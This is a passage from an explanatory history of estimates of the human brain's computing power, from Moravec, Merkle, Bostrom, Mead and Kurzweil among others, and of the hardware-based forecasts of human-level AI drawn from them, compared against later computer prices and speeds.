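| 1976 | PDP-10 comparisons | 10¹² | About ten years, for $1 million |
| 1978 | PDP-10 comparisons | 10¹² | By 2000, for $10 million |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
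| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | The 2020s, for about $1,000 |

### Whether the retina is a fair sample

The journal that published the 1998 paper also printed readers' comments and Moravec's replies. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the roadmap on whole brain emulation, objected that the retina is highly optimised and unusually regular. It has to be flat to do its job, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He thought his figure could be too high, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into ordinary brain tissue. It could also be too low, because the retina must be thin and transparent, and evolution may have found better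 designs elsewhere without those constraints.

Sandberg also argued against scaling by volume, because the brain and retina have different structures. He wrote that the brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons, so it is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But his smaller multiplier gives 10¹² to 10¹³ instructions per second, which is 10 to 100 times less than Moravec's total.

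Moravec replied that volume was a far better guide than neuron count, because evolution can just as easily make two small neurons as one twice as large, using the same material and energy. He expected evolution to get as much computation as possible from each unit of volume. This argument is reasonable for nerve tissue that does similar work, but much of the brain's volume is white matter, bundles of long fibres that carry signals between regions and probably do less computing than the tissue they connect.

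Sandberg offered an alternative that did not use the retina. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons, with each column connected to about 1% of the others, for a total of 10¹⁴ links. At 100 impulses per second and one instruction per impulse, this gives 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec rejected the approach, writing that "It is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it," although he had counted switching events himself in the 1970s. The firing rate explains the whole difference between the two totals, since Sandberg's method also gives 10¹⁴ at one impulse per second, the top of the range that Carlsmith settled on.

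Moravec's method has an advantage over counting the brain's parts, which he explained in reply to a reader, Paul Hughes. Hughes suggested that microtubules, protein filaments inside neurons, might also compute, and that this would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had started from the performance of the whole retina. A 1,000-MIPS computer can produce similar results, so his comparison already includes whatever the retina's cells do internally, unless the retina does something that no one yet suspects.

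That exception is the weak point of the method. A computer running at 1,000 MIPS can detect edges and motion, but the retina may do more than that. Some later models that try to predict how ganglion cells respond to natural scenes need far more computation. Because the method multiplies the retina's figure by 100,000, any underestimate for the retina makes the whole-brain estimate too low by the same factor.

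### Reading a date off the price of computers

Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of a human brain's computing power, but he did not expect anyone to use them for AI. "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human," he asked, when millions of people were available at low cost? He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the computer.

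To estimate when $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS, Moravec plotted the computing power that sum would buy for about 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. It had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. His last entry, a 1997 personal computer, provided 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million would take nearly 20 more doublings, which would happen by 2017 at one doubling a year, by about 2027 at one every 18 months, and by about 2036 at one every two years. He predicted that home computers would have that much power before 2030.

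Forecasts of this kind depend only weakly on the brain estimate. If the brain needs ten times as much computing power as Moravec thought, the date moves by only three or four doublings, or three to seven years. The assumed pace of progress and the price the forecaster considers affordable matter more. Between 1988 and 1998 Moravec raised his requirement tenfold and cut the price tenfold, yet his date barely changed, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he had expected.

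### Hanson's objections

A forecast of when hardware will be powerful enough is also a forecast for AI only if computing power is what limits AI. Moravec argued from history that it was. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because budgets fell as fast as machines improved, and the field made little progress. The computing power available to researchers then began to double every year, and by 1998 programs could read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

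The economist Robin Hanson asked whose computing power Moravec meant. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, a government could speed AI up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the best computer available to anyone in AI, Moravec needed to show that the power of that computer had also stayed flat for thirty years. Moravec answered that the field could never afford supercomputers. A few laboratories had received the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of one, while his desktop workstation gave him 20. He accepted that taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites would have given the others a hundred times the power, or about a seven-year lead, but he expected the political backlash to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's reasoning, progress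 would have been faster even after the cut.

Moravec then built a simple model in which a thousand researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer, work towards an AI that needs 10⁸ MIPS, while the cost of computing halves every year. They succeed in year 20. If seven-eighths of them lose their jobs and the money goes into larger computers, the hardware is ready in year 17. With only ten researchers, it is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets." His doubt implies that the date also depends on how many people are looking for the right programs. Hanson replied that the model still needed to include the number of trials, the cost of each one and the effect of adding researchers. He noted that if adding researchers never became less productive, the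 best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples of progress came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the limit there. Those researchers worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, which faster computers might not help to solve. Moravec replied that they had tried to copy only "the conscious surface of human thought", and that most intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether acquiring that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but maintained that computing power set the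 pace under the conditions of the time.

Moravec's argument was stronger for the senses. In *Ripples and Puddles*, written in 2000, he wrote that the belief in sufficient hardware could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

### What happened to the forecast

Moravec expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough to match the human brain within about a decade of 1998. IBM's Roadrunner met that schedule, reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008. Personal computers fell behind the yearly doubling of the late 1990s. The Foresight Institute quotes a passage that rates them in 2008 as just about a match for a 0.1-gram brain, or roughly 7,000 MIPS on Moravec's scale. If the doubling had continued, $1,000 would have bought about 240,000 MIPS by then.

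Graphics processors, which do thousands of simple calculations at once, made up much of the difference. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 at $1,599, has a peak speed of about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is about half of Moravec's target per dollar, in the decade he named. This comparison favours the card, because his MIPS figures came from tests of general computing and few programs keep a graphics card at its peak. The card also has 24 gigabytes of memory, about 1/4,000 of the 100 million megabytes that Moravec thought the brain held.

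Moravec was wrong to expect that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. In the 2020s companies trained and ran their most capable systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars. His broader claim, that computing power drives progress in AI, has held up better. In an account on the blog New Savanna (2026), a machine-learning researcher describes spending months at Oxford designing specialised vision systems. In early 2021 a simple system trained with vastly more computing power beat them. When he looked for the origins of the idea that computation drives progress, he found Moravec's 1976 essay.

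## Estimates from the nanotechnology and transhumanist circle, 1986–1998

Several people outside AI research took up Moravec's question in the late 1980s and 1990s. Some wrote about nanotechnology, which involves building machines from individual molecules. Others belonged to the transhumanist movement, which hopes to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology. They published mostly in newsletters, on web pages and on internet discussion lists. They often read and thanked one another, so their estimates are not independent.

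### Why they wanted a number

The engineer K. Eric Drexler inspired much of this work. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he proposed building computers with molecule-sized parts and argued that an artificial mind on such hardware could think about a million times faster than a person. This comparison of speeds doesn't require an estimate of the whole brain's computing power. Drexler's best-known estimate of that total came in 2019 and used the functional method.

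Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, did want a total. In his 1988 article on human memory, he welcomed Landauer's low figure of about 10⁹ bits because it made the brain's abilities look "more approachable than we had thought". He took this to suggest that people could build a device with human skills using little more hardware than they already had, if they knew how to organise it. The article appeared in the newsletter of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found.

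Other writers were interested in uploading, the transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Algimantas Malickas, who worked at a mathematics institute in Vilnius, proposed in *Gradual Uploading* (1996) connecting an artificial neural network to a living brain. Over some years the person's memory and other mental functions would spread into the network and survive there when the brain died. Malickas needed to know how large a computer this would take.

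In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, asked when computers would be fast enough for superintelligence. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

### Merkle's energy limit

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, divided the power available to the brain by the energy that one basic operation uses. This resembles the limit method, but Merkle used the energy that nerve fibres actually spend, not the minimum that physics allows, so his limit applies only to brains made of nerve fibres.

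His basic operation was the movement of one impulse along one millimetre of axon. Many axons have a fatty coating, called myelin, with a gap about every millimetre, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. The axon's membrane stores charge like a capacitor. Each impulse discharges the membrane, which the cell must then recharge. The energy involved is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage.

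Merkle estimated the capacitance of a small gap at 3 × 10⁻¹³ farads. The coated stretch between gaps is 500 times longer but has about 250 times less capacitance for its area, so it adds twice as much again, for a total of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads. The voltage is about 0.11 volts. Of this, 0.06 is the difference across a resting membrane, and the rest represents the push from the higher concentration of sodium outside the cell. The result is

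½ × (0.11 volts)² × 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimetre.

The brain uses about 25 watts, which Merkle reduced to 10 because a good part of the energy does no useful computing. Dividing gives

10 watts ÷ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules = 2 × 10¹⁵ impulse-millimetres per second.

To convert this into synaptic operations, he needed the average distance between synapses. Textbooks did not usually give it, so he inferred it from the speed of vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse delays a signal by about one millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses. In that time it probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little beyond. That gives one synapse per millimetre, so 2 × 10¹⁵ impulse-millimetres per second correspond to 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second.

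This last step is the weakest. One hundred synapses is a maximum, and if the signal crossed only ten, the same reasoning would give 2 × 10¹⁴. Merkle also followed a single path through the brain, although an axon branches and reaches thousands of other neurons. In the cortex, an axon forms a synapse every few thousandths of a millimetre, so an impulse that travels one millimetre can reach hundreds of synapses. But most of these fine branches lack myelin, and Merkle noted that impulses in such fibres use more energy. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and he had no measurements to show how far they cancel.

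Merkle compared the energy figure with two other estimates. One multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10¹⁶ synaptic operations per second, and he described the energy figure as "only slightly smaller". But the energy figure was supposed to be an upper limit, and Merkle thought it was probably too generous. The synapse estimate is five times higher, so at least one of its inputs must be too high. If 10¹⁵ synapses share 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, each receives about two impulses per second instead of ten. Merkle therefore had an energy argument against his textbook firing rate fourteen years before Lennie's calculation, but he did not use it that way, and he kept 10¹⁶ as the top of his final range.

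Merkle also compared the brain with the retina. He assumed that each of the retina's million output fibres carries the result of 100 additions, 100 times a second, or 10¹⁰ additions per second in total. This is ten times Moravec's figure, because Moravec assumed only ten images a second. Merkle then multiplied by 100 to 10,000, the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina, and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴. He thought this result was lower than his others because an addition does more work than the passage of one impulse. He concluded that the brain's raw computing power is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second.

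Merkle's wide range was good enough for his purpose. He expected mature nanotechnology to produce a desktop computer that performed 10²⁵ gate operations per second, a gate being a simple switching circuit in a processor. He wrote that such a machine, with the right software, would have the abilities of "a billion to a trillion human beings", figures that come from dividing 10²⁵ by the two ends of his range. The comparison favours the computer because it treats a gate operation as equal to a brain operation, though adding even two 8-bit numbers takes dozens of gate operations. The machine would still equal many millions of people after correcting for this, as it would under almost any plausible estimate of the brain's computing power.

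### Why the multiplication estimates differ

Most of the circle multiplied synapses by firing rates, as Merkle had done in his first comparison. Freitas used the lowest inputs, which gave 10¹⁴ bits per second before he converted the result to FLOP/s. Malickas assumed 10¹¹ neurons, each with 100 to 10,000 synapses and firing 100 to 1,000 times per second, which gave 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ synaptic operations per second.

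Malickas gave several reasons why the true requirement might be lower. Most artificial neural networks represent a neuron's activity as a single number, which takes less computing than simulating each impulse. An uploaded mind would not need the circuits that run the body, and a few transistors could replace the large network that controls the voice. He also noted that not all neurons are active at once. This last point counts against his own firing rates, which he applied to every neuron all the time.

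He concluded that existing computers did not fall very far short, though his own figures show a large gap. He estimated that the most powerful parallel computer available, at 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, could process 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ synapses per second, which is between ten thousand and a hundred million times too few. These figures imply 18 to 180 FLOPs per synaptic operation, which would put his range at roughly 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

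In *UPLOAD*, a message to the transhumanist mailing list Extropians, Eugene Leitl (1997) estimated that simulating the brain would take 10²⁰ operations per second. He assumed 10¹⁵ synapses and a program that performs 100 operations on each of them every millisecond. He calculated that a personal computer of the day, limited by the speed of its memory, would take 32,000 years to simulate one second of brain activity. Storing the brain's 10¹⁷ bits would take 100 million of the best laboratory memory chips, which would weigh 50 tons and use 100 megawatts. He didn't expect nanotechnology to arrive in time to help, because nobody had proved that it was physically possible. He ended by hinting at cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later.

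| Estimate | Synapses | Impulses per second at each synapse | Operations per impulse | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| Malickas, 1996, low | 10¹³ | 100 | 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| Merkle, 1989, synapse count | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Malickas, 1996, high | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 1 | 10¹⁸ |
| Leitl, 1997 | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 100 | 10²⁰ |

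Freitas's estimate is a hundredth of Merkle's entirely because he assumed fewer synapses. He used a tenth as many neurons as most of the others and only 1,000 synapses on each. Bostrom's total is 2,500 times Freitas's because Bostrom assumed 50 times as many synapses, a firing rate 10 times higher and 5 times as much work per impulse. Leitl used as many synapses as Merkle, but his estimate is 10,000 times higher because he allowed 100 times as many events at each synapse and 100 times as much work for each event.

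Firing rates were the least realistic input to these estimates. At Carlsmith's upper figure of one impulse per second, Freitas's total falls to 10¹³, Merkle's to 10¹⁵ and Bostrom's to 2.5 × 10¹⁵, while Malickas's range becomes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. Leitl's figure doesn't change if his program updates every synapse each millisecond whether or not an impulse has arrived.

### Bostrom's lower and upper bounds

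Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He reported the product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, as 10¹⁷ "ops" without explaining why a bit should count as an operation. He treated this as an upper bound because it assumes no neuron's work is redundant. He wrote that in a real brain, large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

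Bostrom used Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, scaled up from the retina, as his lower bound. He thought the cortex was probably at least as redundant as the retina, because evolution has presumably optimised basic tasks such as edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought. Sandberg suspected that scaling up from the retina gave too low a figure for the cortex, but neither could measure how much useful computation a piece of cortex does.

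Which bound applies depends on how engineers build the machine. To get by with 10¹⁴, programmers would have to replace whole groups of neurons with efficient substitutes, as Moravec proposed. Bostrom thought they would probably know how to do this by the time they could model individual neurons and connect them correctly. But they might need to build a working brain before they could learn how to simplify one. In that case, the first human-level AI would need something closer to 10¹⁷.

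He then worked out when supercomputers would reach each figure, starting from the fastest machine of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second.

| Computing power needed | If speed doubles every 12 months | If speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2015 | 2024 |

The dates in the second row fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷ better than the printed 10¹⁷, which computers would reach in about 2014 or 2022 under the same assumptions. Although the bounds differ by a factor of a thousand, their dates differ by only 11 to 16 years. Bostrom allowed up to another decade before AI researchers could use machines of this size.

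The later dates conflict with his own view of Moore's law, the observation that the power of computer chips doubles every year or two. He thought the trend had little predictive value more than about fifteen years ahead, or after about 2012, but his forecast for the upper bound needed it to continue for three to twelve years beyond that.

The trend continued, and both forecasts were accurate. In a note added in 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. His guess about software, which he called a wild one, was less accurate. He supposed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to imitate them. He also wrote that backpropagation, a method of training neural networks by passing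 errors backwards through them, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers used it to train the large AI systems of the 2020s. In 2008 Bostrom added that he had only been making the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put its probability below 50%.

Bostrom also argued that memory would not be the bottleneck. Computers had long offered about one byte of memory for each operation per second, while a synapse seemed to need about one byte of storage and handled 100 signals per second. A fast enough machine would therefore have memory to spare. This conclusion depends on the firing rate. At 0.1 impulses per second and five operations per impulse, a synapse needs only half an operation per second for its byte of storage, so memory becomes the bottleneck.

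The 2005 note also gave a much higher figure for a more detailed simulation. IBM and a Swiss institute had begun the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate 10,000 neurons on a computer running at 2.28 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in the same detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That total corresponds to a brain of roughly 10 billion neurons. Using the 100 billion neurons in his original paper would raise it to 2 × 10²⁰.

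In a later essay, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he assumed that computing power would double only every two years and still expected supercomputers to reach the upper estimate before 2019. "The exact numbers don't matter much here," he wrote, because human-level computing power would almost certainly exist well before 2050.

### Chip designers and neuroscientists

In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design at the California Institute of Technology, made the same estimate that Merkle had made a year earlier. He multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by ten pulses per second to get 10¹⁶ "complex operations" per second. Since the brain runs on a few watts, each operation uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules. A typical microprocessor of the time did ten million operations per second on one watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules each, so Mead estimated that the brain was a billion times more efficient.

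Merkle and Mead agreed on the number but drew different conclusions from it. Merkle took it as a target that ordinary computers would soon pass, and pointed to a machine that IBM was building to perform 10¹² FLOP/s. Mead took it as evidence that engineers were building computers the wrong way. He expected digital chips to become about 100 times more efficient before they reached physical limits, but a digital machine that matched one brain would still use 10 megawatts. He blamed the waste on chips using most of their energy to charge wires and switching about 10,000 transistors for each operation. He and his colleagues were building analog chips, which compute with continuously varying currents as nerve membranes do.

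Stanford's *Our Technology* credits Mead with correctly predicting that one instruction on a modern computer would use ten million times as much energy as the brain uses to activate one synapse. Graphics processors are considerably more efficient than that. An RTX 4090 draws about 450 watts at a peak of 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or less than 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation. Reaching 10¹⁶ operations per second would take about 125 cards and 56 kilowatts, which is a small fraction of Mead's 10 megawatts but still thousands of times the power a brain uses. Both calculations treat one computer operation as equal to one synaptic operation, which Mead assumed without argument.

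The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski and the philosopher Patricia Churchland estimated in *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience* (1993) that a honeybee's brain performs about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a thousand times more than the most powerful computers they knew of. They called the estimate rough and conservative and did not show how they had reached it. A bee has about a million neurons, so each would perform ten million operations per second. If human neurons did the same, a brain with 100 billion of them would perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, a hundred times Mead's figure. Sejnowski and Churchland did not make this extrapolation.

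Their energy figure suggests that they were counting smaller operations than Mead was. They estimated that the bee's brain uses less than 10 microwatts, or at most 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, about 5,000 times less than Merkle's figure for the energy needed to move an impulse one millimetre. That is too little for a neuron to send an impulse for each operation, so the total makes more sense if it includes the continuous processing inside dendrites, which they emphasised elsewhere in the chapter.

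Simulating that processing in full would take far more computing power. Sejnowski and Churchland wrote that a powerful workstation needed minutes to simulate one millisecond of a single neuron's activity, because it had to solve thousands of linked equations in very short time steps. If the workstation did ten million operations per second and took one minute, real-time simulation would need 6 × 10¹¹ operations per second for each neuron, and about 6 × 10²² for 100 billion neurons.

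Specialists using the multiplication method therefore got much the same answers as the nanotechnologists and transhumanists. The British chip designer Steve Furber was still using similar figures in *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (2004). He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 10,000 inputs each, firing at a few tens of impulses per second, and concluded that a computer would have to handle around 10¹⁶ connections per second. Bostrom and Malickas assumed higher average rates, of 100 or more impulses per second, which put Bostrom's total and most of Malickas's range above Mead's figure. Neither group used a rate as low as modern measurements suggest.

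The circle had more influence on later lists of estimates. Merkle, Freitas and Leitl attended the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the whole brain emulation roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom's table for the roadmap includes computing estimates by Merkle, Freitas, Malickas and Bostrom, but none by Mead or by Sejnowski and Churchland. AI Impacts later reproduced the table.

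## Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations per second, 1999–2024

Ray Kurzweil brought these estimates to far more readers than the transhumanists' newsletters and mailing lists had. In popular books published in 1999, 2005, 2012 and 2024, he used the brain's computing power to help predict when machines would overtake people. He expected AI to match human intelligence by 2029. For about 2045 he predicted the Singularity, when people would merge with AI and "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes this phrase. He has kept both dates but has lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power from 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second to 10¹⁴.

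### The estimate, book by book

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil used the multiplication method:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil (2001) repeated the sum in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and called his inputs "conservatively high".

The rate of 200 calculations per second for each connection is the least realistic of Kurzweil's three figures. He gave no source for it in the essay. He described it as the speed at which a connection works, and said electronic circuits were about ten million times faster. His estimate assumes that every connection works at this full speed all the time, but von Neumann had already called that rate abnormally high for a neuron. Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 per second is 200 to 2,000 times lower, and would cut the total to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴.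 Kurzweil's other choices were low, which partly offsets this. He assumed 1,000 connections per neuron, the bottom of the current range, and counted only one calculation per impulse.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he put the brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ calculations per second. He explained the two ends of the range in an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. The lower figure was for a computer that reproduces what each region of the brain does. The higher one was for simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection, which he thought uploading a particular person would require. For this he halved the rate to 100 events per second and allowed 1,000 calculations for each:

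10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 10² events per second × 10³ calculations = 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

At Carlsmith's firing rates, the same sum gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. All the dates in the appendix use the lower figure of 10¹⁶.

*How to Create a Mind* (2012) gave 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which Kurzweil derived from a theory of the neocortex, the part of the cerebral cortex that does most of our thinking. He told *Fortune* (2013) that the neocortex is one module of roughly 100 neurons repeated about 300 million times. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and all use the same algorithm. He admitted that many neuroscientists think different regions work differently. The theory makes the brain look easier to copy, and a review on the website Fourmilab noted that 300 million nearly identical modules are much less daunting than billions of separate neurons.

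Dividing 10¹⁴ by 300 million gives about 330,000 calculations per second for each module, or 3,300 for each neuron. The module count is doubtful, because 300 million modules of 100 neurons make 30 billion neurons, nearly twice the usual count of 16 billion for the whole cortex. The theory also leaves out the cerebellum, which helps control movement and contains most of the brain's neurons.

In a self-interview on the *About The Author* page of *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil said that he had already derived about 10¹⁴ for the 2005 book, and had used a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ "to be conservative". He added that Moravec had reached the same figure from the retina. But the 2005 book's dates depend on 10¹⁶, so he had in effect moved from the top of his range to the bottom. He kept 10¹⁴ in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), according to the blog review *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024).

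### From a price curve to a date

Kurzweil got his dates much as Moravec did, by finding when a cheap computer would match the brain. He plotted the speed that $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy with each of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. That speed doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

He explained this acceleration with what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Suppose that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them. Suppose also that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of computers, because engineers use each generation to design the next. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, and Kurzweil calls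 this double exponential growth. The theory doesn't say how fast any of this happens, so he chose constants to match the historical data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10ˣ, where x = 6 × 3.4ᵗ − 11

and t is the number of centuries since 1900. In 1900 x is −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours or so. In 2000 x is 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second, and in 2023 it is 16. For a brain of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the formula gives the dates that Kurzweil printed:

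- In 2023, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain.
- In 2037, one cent buys it.
- In 2049, $1,000 buys the computing power of ten billion human brains, or 10²⁶ calculations per second.

His 2001 essay gave the same three dates for a brain of 2 × 10¹⁶, because doubling the requirement delays the dates by less than a year. For the years after 2000 he also assumed that computers would mostly do the simple calculations of neural networks. He expected these to cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones, and counted that as a gain of about six years.

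Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity depends on how much computing power the world buys as well as on its price. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument from the 2005 book's claim that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. People already spent more than $10¹¹ a year on computation, which at that price would buy 10²⁵ calculations per second, a tenth of the power of all human brains. Spending would rise and prices would keep falling, so within about another fifteen years machines would far exceed that total. AI Impacts concludes that Kurzweil arrived at 2045 largely by extrapolating hardware and guessing how much machine computation would transform society. His early-2030s price forecast is more cautious than the formula in his appendix, which reaches 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2026.

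### What $1,000 bought

Computing became much cheaper after 2005, but not as fast as the formula predicted. Kurzweil reported in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, doubling about every sixteen months. The formula gives a rise of about 220,000 times over the same period, about 20 times the increase he reported.

Kurzweil has given two figures for how much computing a dollar currently buys. He put it at half a trillion calculations per second in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, and at 135 billion in an interview with Science Friday, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. In both, he said that computing per dollar had improved 75 quadrillion times since 1939, which fits only the higher figure. On either figure, $1,000 bought enough computing to match a brain that performs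 10¹⁴ calculations per second, but 20 to 75 times too little for one that performs 10¹⁶. Whether his forecast for 2023 came true therefore depends on which of his estimates of the brain's computing power one uses.

His price data are also generous. The last two points on the 2024 book's chart are for Google's specialised AI chips, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?*. Customers can rent these chips but not buy them, so Kurzweil had to work out an equivalent price. Hardware that people could buy gave less for the money:

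| Hardware | Peak FLOP/s | Price | FLOP/s for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100, 2020 price | 10¹⁴ | about $10,000 | 10¹³ |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 2022 | 8 × 10¹³ | $1,599 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, 2025 | 10¹⁴ | $1,999 | 5 × 10¹³ |

By this measure, $1,000 in early 2025 still bought only half the computing speed of Kurzweil's lower estimate and a two-hundredth of his higher one. The price and speed of the V100, a data-centre chip, come from Carlsmith. The V100's speed is for 16-bit numbers, while the RTX cards' speeds are for 32-bit numbers. The RTX cards run several times faster on the shorter numbers that neural networks often use.

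His other hardware forecasts were also somewhat early. In 2001 he expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010, and the fastest machine he could cite in 2012, IBM's Sequoia, ran at about 10¹⁶. In 2012 he expected personal computers to reach 10¹⁴ routinely well before the end of the decade, but the RTX 4090, a top-of-the-range graphics card, fell slightly short in 2022.

### How much the dates depend on the estimate

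Kurzweil acknowledged in 2001 that other estimates for the brain differed from his by orders of magnitude, but said this would move his dates by only a few years. He once said that even a billionfold difference would delay them by only a quarter of a century. His formula supports this, but only because it assumes that progress accelerates. By 2023, computing power per dollar doubles every eleven months in the formula, so an estimate ten times higher delays the date by three years, and one a hundred times higher delays it by six.

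At the actual pace of one doubling every sixteen months, a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computing power delays the year when $1,000 of computing matches it by about four and a half years. A hundredfold increase delays it by nearly nine years, and a billionfold increase by forty. The table gives that year for several estimates. The last column assumes that $1,000 bought 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2024 and that the sixteen-month doubling holds.

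| Calculations per second needed | Kurzweil's 2005 formula | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2017 | 2021 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2020 | 2025 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2026 | 2034 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2032 | 2043 |

Raising the brain estimate from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second delays the date by 15 years on the formula and 22 years on the slower trend. Irregular progress can matter as much. The blogger found that the best price on Kurzweil's chart hardly improved between 1978 and 1988, and a pause of that length delays the date more than a hundredfold error in the brain estimate would. The date also assumes a $1,000 computer. A laboratory willing to spend $1 million would match the brain about ten years earlier on the formula and thirteen years earlier on the slower trend.

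The table also helps explain how Kurzweil could keep his dates while changing his estimate. Cutting the requirement from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴ should have brought the hardware date forward by six years, but slower progress on prices pushed it back by about as much. The 2029 forecast also left some room for delay, since in 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of about a thousand brains by 2030.

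In the 2024 book he noted that the consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had moved to his 2029 date by May 2022. This is weak support for his method, because he attributed the move to the rapid progress of large language models, and the forecasters could have reached 2029 without estimating the brain's computing power.

### The software objection

The most common objection to hardware forecasts is that a fast enough computer is useless without the right program. Carlsmith lists the computer scientists Jaron Lanier and Stuart Russell among those who raised it. Kurzweil agreed in 2001 that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he called software the more controversial half of his forecast.

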